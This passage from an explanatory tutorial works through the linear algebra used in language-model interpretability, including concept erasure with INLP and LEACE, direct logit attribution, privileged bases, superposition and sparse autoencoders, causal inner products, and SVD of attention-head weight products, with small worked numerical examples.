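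In code, people usually call a function for QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a product QR. If the columns of the original matrix are the directions and none is a linear combination of the others, the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for the subspace they span, and R contains the coefficients for rebuilding the directions from that basis. The projection of a vector h onto the subspace is $QQ^Th$, and removing it leaves $h - QQ^Th$. Using the original matrix in place of Q causes the error above.

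Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used such a basis to study how the language model BERT chooses between "is" and "are". They found eight perpendicular directions that distinguished singular from plural subjects. Because the basis is orthonormal, a vector's coordinate along each direction is just a dot product. Subtracting the projection once sets these coordinates to zero. Subtracting it twice reverses their signs, which would change (2, 1) in the sentiment example to (−0.4, −2.2), with a score of −2. Hao and Linzen got their strongest results by subtracting it five times. When they did this at the eighth layer, BERT went from getting 91.7% of verbs right to getting 84.6% wrong.

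The reversed answers show that the altered vectors gave BERT the opposite grammatical number, whereas accuracy near 50% would have shown only that the information was gone. Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by altering the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs. This did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, but the same change along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by an average of 52.8.

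Grammatical number may need even fewer dimensions in other models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for directions along which activations varied and which affected the choice of verb, then tested them with QR decomposition and the projection $QQ^T$. One direction was enough in each of six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Removing it worsened agreement, and reversing it made the models prefer the wrong verb.

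### Erasing a concept: INLP and LEACE

Removing one probe's direction often leaves enough information to train another probe. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from all the data, and repeats this with a new classifier until classifiers do no better than guessing. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it sends to zero. Hao and Linzen found their eight directions with INLP.

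INLP avoids the error with u and v because each new classifier is trained on data with no component along the earlier directions, so its direction is perpendicular to them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this and note that a product of projection matrices is not generally a projection. They found that multiplying many such matrices accumulates rounding errors, so their program recomputes the combined projection each time.

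In a test of INLP on word vectors with male or female associations, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%. Linear erasure isn't guaranteed to stop nonlinear classifiers, and later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, which removes the difference between the two groups' averages, could do about as well against linear classifiers as those 35 rounds. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explained why this works by proving that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average.

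Half of the proof is short and starts from the fact that a linear function's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average. For the usual measures of error, which are convex, the average error over a group is at least the error of that average output. So if all groups share the same average, a linear classifier can't have a lower average error than one that gives the same output every time.

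So making the averages equal is enough, and plain projection does that without any covariance matrix. Belrose and colleagues need the covariance matrix for a second aim, which is to change the activations as little as possible. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For the four true and false statements above it is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

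The 9s off the diagonal show that the two coordinates mostly rise and fall together. Plain removal of the difference δ = (2, 0) makes the averages equal by setting the first coordinate to zero. The four points become (0, 3), (0, −3), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the average squared distance they move is 10. Most of the first coordinate had nothing to do with truth and could be predicted from the second. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal, but it keeps this predictable part. It sends the points to (3, 3), (−3, −3), (3, 3) and (−3, −3), so the average squared distance is only 1.

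For a concept with two values, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$x - \frac{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}(x - m)}{\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

This is the projection formula with the overall average m subtracted first and $\Sigma^{-1}$, the matrix that undoes Σ, inside both dot products. In the example, m is zero and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is (2, −2), because Σ sends (2, −2) to δ = (2, 0). For the point (4, 3) the fraction is 2/4, so LEACE subtracts half of δ and gives (3, 3). The vector (2, −2) points the same way as (1, −1), the direction that separated the statements perfectly. Marks and Tegmark use a closely related correction to make a probe built from a difference of averages more accurate.

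The same result comes from rescaling the data so that every direction has equal variance, projecting at a right angle, and then undoing the rescaling. In the original coordinates, this projection is usually oblique, meaning points do not move at a right angle to the subspace where they land.

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in BERT's 768-dimensional activations. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but classifiers could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, because the average activations for the 18 parts of speech differ from the overall average along at most 17 independent directions.

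They also erased parts of speech at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that neither corrects for correlated coordinates nor subtracts the average. Removing random directions had almost no effect. A researcher using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

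Researchers still use LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats it as the main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset, and contrasts this with erasing the concept within each category of a task. The two differ because groups with equal averages overall can have unequal averages in part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a classifier might fail to detect gender across all professions but still detect it among nurses.

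### Emotion directions and sentiment

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) combined nearly all these operations to test whether directions for emotions affect how two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, classify texts as positive or negative. They computed average activations for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, from 7,417 labelled texts, then subtracted the average of the other seven emotions from each one.

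These eight directions add up to zero, so each is a combination of the others and they span at most seven dimensions. QR decomposition, used carelessly, would return eight basis vectors, with the last determined by rounding error. Khan and colleagues instead used SVD, which shows how many directions are independent, and kept only those.

They first tested how much information about sentiment the directions capture. A probe given only a tweet's eight dot products with the emotion directions classified its sentiment with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Probes using random directions reached 53.11% and 54.22%, while probes using the full activation reached 91.70% and 93.46%. The emotion subspace also contained 59% and 57% of the squared length of a sentiment direction computed from labelled tweets. A random seven-dimensional subspace of the smaller model's 896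 dimensions would contain 7/896, or 0.78%, on average.

Projection had its most striking effect on an overall direction that Khan and colleagues built by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones. In the smaller model, this direction's cosine similarity with the sentiment direction from tweets was 0.076. The similarity rose to 0.717 after they projected out the direction along which neutral texts varied most, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those texts. In steering tests, the overall direction had a smaller effect than the strongest of 50 random directions before the projection and a larger effect after it.

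Finally, they removed the whole emotion subspace with $h - QQ^Th$, using the directions without the clean-up. On 600 tweets, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 9.33 percentage points and the larger model's by 9.67. Removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by less than one point. That comparison is unfair, though, because activations have much larger components along the emotion directions than along random ones. In the smaller model, removing the emotion subspace removed 4.66% of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.77% for a random subspace.

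So Khan and colleagues repeated the test, subtracting only enough of the emotion projection to match the size of the random change. On tweets, the extra loss from removing emotion directions fell to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On film reviews it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' answers on tweets are therefore somewhat sensitive to these directions, but much of the earlier, larger estimate came from the size of the change. The remaining effect may also come from sentiment rather than emotion, since the subspace contains over half of the sentiment direction.

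### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides a token's logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. The final residual stream is the sum of their outputs (26 vectors in GPT-2 small), so its dot product with the token's unembedding vector can be split into one dot product per component. Each of these is that component's share of the logit. The unembedding vector is a row of the unembedding matrix, or a column in code that stores the transpose.

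To find out why a model gave one token a higher logit than another, researchers often subtract the second token's unembedding vector from the first's and take the dot product of each component's output with the difference. Suppose the difference is (1, −0.5) and three components add (2, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2) to the residual stream. Their dot products with the difference are 1.5, 1.5 and −2. These add up to 1, which is also the dot product of the summed outputs, (2, 2), with the difference. The total alone would not show that the third component lowered the first token's logit relative to the second's.

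The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to a software library for such experiments, computes a logit difference of this kind in GPT-2 small. After the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", the logit for "John" is 4.276 higher than the logit for "Mary". This makes "John" about 72 times as probable, since softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. When John gives the milk instead, the difference is −2.738.

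Attribution measures only a component's direct contribution to the logits, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) specifies in its definition. In the circuit Redwood Research found for sentences like this one, the heads that detect the repeated name act through later heads, so their direct contribution can be small even though the answer depends on them.

Layer normalisation complicates this read, as it does any other, and the usual solution is again to treat its divisor as fixed. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the shares calculated this way summed to within 0.04 of the true logit difference of 4.31.

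But attribution can credit the wrong component even when the contributions add up to the correct logit. Suppose a model's final step divides the stream by its length, the stream is (3, 4), and a token's unembedding vector is (1, 0). The logit is 3/5 = 0.6. If another component adds a second (3, 4), the stream becomes (6, 8) and the logit stays at 6/10 = 0.6. The new component didn't change the logit, yet attribution with a fixed divisor of 10 gives it half the credit.

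*READ* (2026), a paper on explaining a video model's outputs, corrects this by subtracting from the unembedding vector its projection onto the stream. In the example, this leaves (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), whose dot product with (3, 4) is zero, so the idle component gets no credit. In the video model, the removed part made up 32–44% of the vector. A typical block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block by 97%, too far for a single correction at the end to be accurate. The method therefore also averages the corrected vector over each block's change to the stream.

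## Why does the choice of basis matter?

The numbers in an activation depend on the basis, so only some of the patterns in them would remain if someone rewrote the same model in another basis. A newcomer who notices that one of the 768 entries in a GPT-2 activation is unusually large needs to know whether that pattern depends on the basis. This is a good reason for Nanda and Smith to put basis and change of basis at the top of their list, although they don't state it.

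### Rotations and other changes of basis

Take the activation x = (2, 1) and the difference y = (3, 4) from the sentiment example. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) form an orthonormal basis, which is the usual one turned by about 53°. The new coordinates are dot products with these two vectors, so this matrix computes them:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

It gives (2, −1) for x and (5, 0) for y. All the coordinates but one have changed, but x still has length √5, y still has length 5, and their dot product is still 10. This holds for any orthogonal matrix, because $Q^TQ$ is the identity:

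$$(Qx) \cdot (Qy) = x^T Q^T Q\, y = x \cdot y$$

The basis vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not at a right angle. In this basis, x has coordinates (1, 1), because it is the sum of the two vectors, and y has coordinates (−1, 4). The dot product of these coordinates is 3 instead of 10, and the cosine similarity computed from them is 0.51 instead of 0.89. This discrepancy answers Nanda and Smith's bonus question about what makes an orthonormal basis different.

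*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of basis leave them unchanged. The table gives a simplified selection.

| Measurement | After a rotation | After any other invertible change |
|---|---|---|
| Individual coordinates | different | different |
| Dimension of a subspace | same | same |
| Score of a linear probe, with its weights converted to match | same | same |
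| Cosine similarity and right angles | same | usually different |
| Lengths and distances | same | usually different |

### Why the residual stream has no special axes

Suppose a matrix $W_1$ writes to the residual stream and a later matrix $W_2$ reads from it. Their combined effect is $W_2W_1$, and inserting $Q^TQ$ between them changes nothing:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 Q^T)(Q W_1)$$

So we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^T$. To convert a whole model, we multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^T$ on the right. The stream is a sum, so rotating each term rotates the whole sum, and the stream holds $Qh$ where it used to hold $h$. Each matrix $W$ that read from the stream is now $WQ^T$, and its output is unchanged because $WQ^TQh = Wh$.

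For example, suppose a component writes (2, 1) and a neuron reads along (3, 4), so the dot product is 10. In the rotated model, the component writes (2, −1) and the neuron reads along (5, 0), and the dot product is again 10. Both models give the same output for every text, but the neuron now seems to depend on only one entry of the stream instead of two.

Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its individual coordinates special.

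### Where individual coordinates do matter

ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately. It leaves the neuron values (2, 1) unchanged. But if they are first rotated to (2, −1), ReLU returns (2, 0), and rotating back gives (1.2, 1.6). Neurons do have a privileged basis, because rotating their values before ReLU and undoing the rotation afterward can change the result. The same is true of GPT-2's GELU. The residual stream can still be rotated, because the inverse rotation in the weights that read from it cancels the rotation before the nonlinear step.

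In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable when the basis is privileged, and that even a privileged basis doesn't guarantee interpretable neurons.

Queries and keys in an attention head have even less fixed geometry than the residual stream, since only the dot product of a query with a key affects the output. Suppose the query is (3, 1) and two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 4 and 2. Now double the first entry of every key and halve the first entry of every query. The scores are still 4 and 2, but the keys, which were at a right angle, now have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Yao and colleagues use this kind of freedom to criticise KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their similarity to each other. They don't dispute that it works, but two versions of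 the same model could discard different keys. (Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which limits this freedom without removing it.)

### What normalisation and training change

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace Q in the derivation, with its inverse in place of $Q^T$. Normalisation narrows the choice. Models such as LLaMA use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This divisor depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation preserves it, but a matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes it.

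RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned amount, which treats entries differently. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, one has to fold these amounts into the next matrix before rotating. GPT-2's layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the vector's projection onto (1, 1, …, 1). This makes that direction special, but still no single entry. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, avoids this problem by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. After that, any rotation works. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on the same fact to run language models with 4-bit numbers, so the argument is sound enough for practical engineering.

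Yet some entries of the residual stream do stand out in trained models. Tim Dettmers found entries in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, saw a similar pattern in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch.

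They measured the pattern with kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when extreme values are more common. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation should be roughly normally distributed. The measured kurtosis was far higher than 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the activations.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing layer normalisation with a rotation-friendly version didn't remove them. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they rotated every matrix in a trained model, and its loss barely changed. This made rounding an unlikely explanation and confirmed the derivation on a real network. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual optimiser for training transformers.

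Adam scales each weight's step using only that weight's past gradients, so its steps depend on the basis. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves along that line however the basis is rotated. Adam's first step has the same size for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so it moves along (1, 1). If the basis is rotated so that its first axis points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0). Adam then moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original basis, so training on the same data would produce a different model.

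In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is strong evidence, but only for a small model trained on children's stories. Repeating the test on a large model would take a lot of compute, because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

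A large entry in GPT-2's residual stream may therefore be a by-product of the optimiser, and its position alone is not evidence that it represents a concept. A few huge entries can still distort an analysis by dominating a dot product or cosine similarity.

### More directions than dimensions

A basis for a 768-dimensional space has exactly 768 vectors, but a language model may need to represent many more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is roughly a property of the input. They demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then estimate x as ReLU($W^Th + b$).

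In one experiment, a network compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions. When most features were active at once, it kept only the five most important ones. As the features became sparser (more often zero), the network stored more than five by no longer keeping all their directions at right angles to each other. At first it stored the extra features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without ReLU always kept just five.

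Three unit vectors in the plane show what this costs:

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

The feature vectors a, b and c are 120° apart and add up to zero, with a = (1, 0). Suppose an activation contains only feature a, with strength 2, so it is (2, 0). Adding a + b + c doesn't change it, so it also equals 3a + b + c. The strengths (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) therefore describe the same activation, as do infinitely many others.

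Dot products no longer recover the strengths either. The dot products of (2, 0) with a, b and c are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths, but this only works reliably when few features are active. If a and b are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so applying ReLU gives the right features at half their strength. If all three are active with strength 1, the activation is zero and the strengths can't be recovered.

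A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions from activations. For each direction, it takes the dot product of the activation with a separate reading vector, adds a constant and applies ReLU. This gives a strength, or code, that is never negative. The SAE then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its code and adding the results to a constant vector. A common training method penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the sum of the codes. In the example, the codes (2, 0, 0) add up to 2 and (3, 1, 1) add up to 5, so the penalty on the sum favours the first description.

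An SAE usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs with 8 and 32 times as many, or 512 and 2,048 directions for a toy model with a 64-dimensional stream. These directions can't form a basis, because at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. The preference for few active features makes the codes nearly unique, but that preference is an assumption about the model rather than a fact of linear algebra.

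Looking for features along single directions often gives interpretable results. Anthropic researchers found an SAE direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this result, but also lists features that don't fit on a single direction, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

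McCann's main experiment connects SAEs with the arbitrary basis of the residual stream, using nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations, the SAE worked almost as well as on its own model. The fitted rotations looked random. However, directions from different copies' SAEs already matched closely before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should have destroyed nearly all such matches. Differences between copies may therefore involve more than a rotation.

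### Probes and steering vectors in dual spaces

A probe and a steering vector have the same format in code, but they transform differently under a change of basis. Suppose we double the first entry of every activation. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. In general, if activations change from h to Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av and a probe w becomes $(A^{-1})^Tw$.

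The probe vector w belongs to the dual space, the set of linear functions that turn a vector into a number. For a rotation, $(Q^{-1})^T$ is Q itself, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way and the distinction seems to disappear. Comparing the two by cosine similarity therefore assumes that the usual dot product is the right one. Yao and colleagues found that researchers often make this comparison without stating this assumption. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless both have lengths close to one.

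Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argued that training doesn't single out the usual dot product. Let λ be the model's final vector for a text and γ the unembedding vector of a possible next token. The logit is λ · γ. Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with $(A^{-1})^T\lambda$ leaves all logits the same, but changes the dot products between one unembedding vector and another. The training loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one A over another. (RMSNorm does compute lengths in the usual way, so a real model's architecture is less neutral than this formula.)

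A made-up four-word vocabulary shows why this matters for steering. Let the unembedding vectors be (−2, 0) for "king", (0, 1) for "queen", (0, −1) for the French "roi" and (2, 0) for "reine". Going from male to female always adds (2, 1), and from English to French always adds (2, −1). If we steer towards "female" by adding (2, 1) to the final vector, the logit of "queen" rises by 5 relative to "king", but that of "roi" also rises by 3 relative to "king", so the model becomes more likely to switch to French.

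Park and colleagues wanted an inner product, or generalised dot product, that avoids this. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language can here. A causal inner product is one that makes all such pairs orthogonal. To find it, they assumed that the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated across words picked at random from the vocabulary. This leaves several candidates, from which they chose the simplest:

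$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^T \Sigma^{-1} v$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. LEACE uses an inverse covariance matrix in the same way, but computes it from activations. In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is now 2 − 2 = 0. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ also converts the reading vector (2, 1) into the steering vector (1, 2). Adding (1, 2) raises "queen" by 4 relative to "king" and leaves "roi" level with "king".

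### The test and the replies

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as male to female, singular to plural and French to Spanish. They computed each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the two words in each pair. Held-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as different verb endings, were not.

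The steering test also worked. The model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding a small amount of the converted male-to-female vector changed it to "Queen", and adding more pushed "king" out of the top five. In similar tests, steering towards "female" raised "queen" over "king" without favouring the capitalised "King".

But the usual dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal version was still clearly better. For example, under the causal version, the direction for word frequency overlapped much less with the directions for many separable concepts. In Gemma-2B, the usual dot product didn't reflect meaning, while the causal version still worked.

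The forum post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* disputes that orthogonality shows anything about meaning. Its experiments reuse code from a follow-up paper by the same group. Joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated objects were also nearly orthogonal, as were concepts computed from an untrained, random unembedding matrix. This happens because multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which turns the causal inner product into the usual dot product, spreads the vocabulary evenly in all directions, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, their typical cosine similarity is 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

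This objection is convincing against using orthogonality as evidence. The exceptions for related concepts don't fully answer it, because those concepts often share words. The differences from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" both start from the vector for "accept", so they overlap whatever the words mean. The steering results are harder to dismiss, since near-orthogonality alone wouldn't make "queen" the most likely word. The objection also doesn't affect the argument that training leaves the choice of dot product open.

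The theory covers only the final vector before the unembedding, as Park and colleagues acknowledge and Lee and colleagues stress, while researchers mostly probe and steer at intermediate layers. Some have used the causal inner product anyway. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), for example, uses it to prepare data for an SAE. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the directions this inner product picks out help to map activations from one language onto another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, they gave no measurable improvement over a randomised comparison.

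## What do matrix products, rank and SVD reveal about weights?

The weight matrices in an attention head are hard to interpret one at a time. $W_V$ turns a residual stream vector into a value vector of 64 numbers, none of which has a fixed meaning. The product of $W_O$ and $W_V$ is easier to study because it maps residual stream vectors to residual stream vectors. Researchers therefore usually multiply weight matrices first, then use SVD to find the directions that matter in the product. They use eigenvalues more narrowly, mainly to test whether a head copies what it reads.

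### The QK and OV products

In the earlier formula for a head's output, $W_O$ stands outside the sum over positions. It can move inside because it is a linear map:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ the OV matrix. It determines what an attention head copies from a position it attends to. In GPT-2 small, the matrix is 768 × 768.

The attention fractions $A_{ij}$ come from dot products of queries with keys. Leaving out biases and the fixed rescaling, the score for positions i and j is

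$$(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, is also 768 × 768 and determines which tokens the head attends to. Nobody would run a model using these combined matrices, since multiplying by the separate factors is much faster.

The rank-1 matrix M from the earlier examples could be the OV matrix of a toy head whose values are single numbers:

$$W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = M$$

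Doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ gives the same M and the same behaviour, so M describes the head better than either factor does.

Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, whose entries show how much attending to one token directly raises the logit of another. The entries of $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ show how strongly one token attends to another. Elhage and colleagues read the largest entries of both products in models with one attention layer and no MLP layers. For example, some heads attended from the fragment "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and then raised the logit of "alph".

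The products also explained a type of mistake. One head raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Once the head attends to "keep", its effect on the logits doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it also made "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

### Why the products have low rank

With 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, a head's token-to-token OV matrix has 50,257² entries, or about 2.5 billion. But its rank is at most 64, by the rule from the HDU CS Wiki's self-test that a product AB can't have a higher rank than either factor. Every output of AB is an output of A, so the rank of AB can't exceed the rank of A. It can't exceed the rank of B either, because the outputs of B fill a subspace whose dimension is the rank of B, and applying a linear map like A can't increase that dimension.

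In the token-to-token matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, $W_V$ outputs a vector of 64 numbers, which $W_O$ takes as input. So one can store the matrix as two factors, $W_U W_O$ with 50,257 × 64 entries and $W_V W_E$ with 64 × 50,257, which together contain 6.4 million numbers, about 390 times fewer than the full product.

A head may use fewer dimensions in practice than the limit of 64 allows. *SVD-Attention* (2026) examines this for QK matrices by looking for directions that real inputs leave unused.

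### Eigenvalues and the copying test

A head copies if attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to find such heads without reading the billions of entries in a head's token-to-token OV matrix. If T is this matrix and Tv = λv for a positive number λ, then attending to the weighted mixture of tokens v raises the logits of the same mixture. For example, if plural words have positive weights in v and singular words have negative ones, plural words tend to raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular words.

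A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a head is unlikely to have mostly positive eigenvalues by chance. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy according to this test, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the matrix entries directly.

They warned that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. For example, this matrix for a vocabulary of two tokens has eigenvalues 3 and 1:

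$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Yet attending to the second token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) and (1, −1), are far from perpendicular. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, 5 − 1 = 4, so they still guarantee that the tokens raise their own logits on average.

There is also no agreed definition of copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of a particular token. They considered other tests, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but found none conclusive. They kept the eigenvalue test as strong but imperfect evidence.

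Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,257 × 50,257 matrix directly would be very slow. Fortunately, AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, a tool for working with such products, includes a short proof. If BAv = kv, then

$$AB(Av) = A(BAv) = k(Av)$$

so Av is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue k. (When k isn't zero, Av can't be zero either, because BAv would then be zero.) Swapping A and B proves the converse.

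For a head in GPT-2 small, let A be $W_U W_O$ and B be $W_V W_E$. Then BA is only 64 × 64, but its eigenvalues include all the nonzero eigenvalues of the much larger matrix AB. For M, the reversed product is (1 2) times the column (3, 1), which equals 5, the only nonzero eigenvalue of M.

### SVD step by step

Eigenvectors are little help with a matrix that turns every vector, as this one does:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

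Its eigenvalues are complex numbers, so it has no eigenvectors that one could draw in the plane. SVD instead looks for perpendicular input directions whose outputs are also perpendicular. The squared length of Nx is $x^T N^T N x$, so the calculation starts with

$$N^T N = \begin{pmatrix} 52 & 36 \\ 36 & 73 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is symmetric, meaning it equals its transpose. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Here the eigenvectors are (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 100, and (−0.8, 0.6), with eigenvalue 25. These eigenvectors are the input directions of N, and the square roots of the eigenvalues, 10 and 5, are its singular values.

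Applying N to the input directions gives (10, 0) and (0, 5). Dividing by the singular values leaves the output directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). N is therefore the sum of two rank-1 pieces:

$$N = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Papers usually write the sum as $N = U \Sigma V^T$, with the output directions as the columns of U, the input directions as the columns of V and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. (This Σ isn't a covariance matrix.)

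Keeping only the first piece gives the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). No other matrix of rank 1 is closer to N, measured by the sum of the squared differences between entries. The squared entries of N add up to 125, which equals 10² + 5². The first piece accounts for the 10², or 80% of the total.

The difference between eigenvalues and singular values is clearest for a matrix that reads one direction and writes to another:

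$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

R sends (0, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, 0) to zero. Applying R twice always gives zero, so all its eigenvalues are zero, but it has a singular value of 2. A researcher who looked only at eigenvalues would conclude that R does nothing. As an OV matrix, R would move information from the second coordinate to the first, which is a real effect but not copying.

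Papers differ in which singular vectors they treat as inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies the image-and-text model CLIP, writes activations as rows, so the left singular vectors (the columns of U) are the directions a head reads from. Here activations are columns, so a head reads along the right singular vectors. Mixing up the two conventions means mistaking the directions a head reads from for those it writes to.

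### PCA is SVD of centred data

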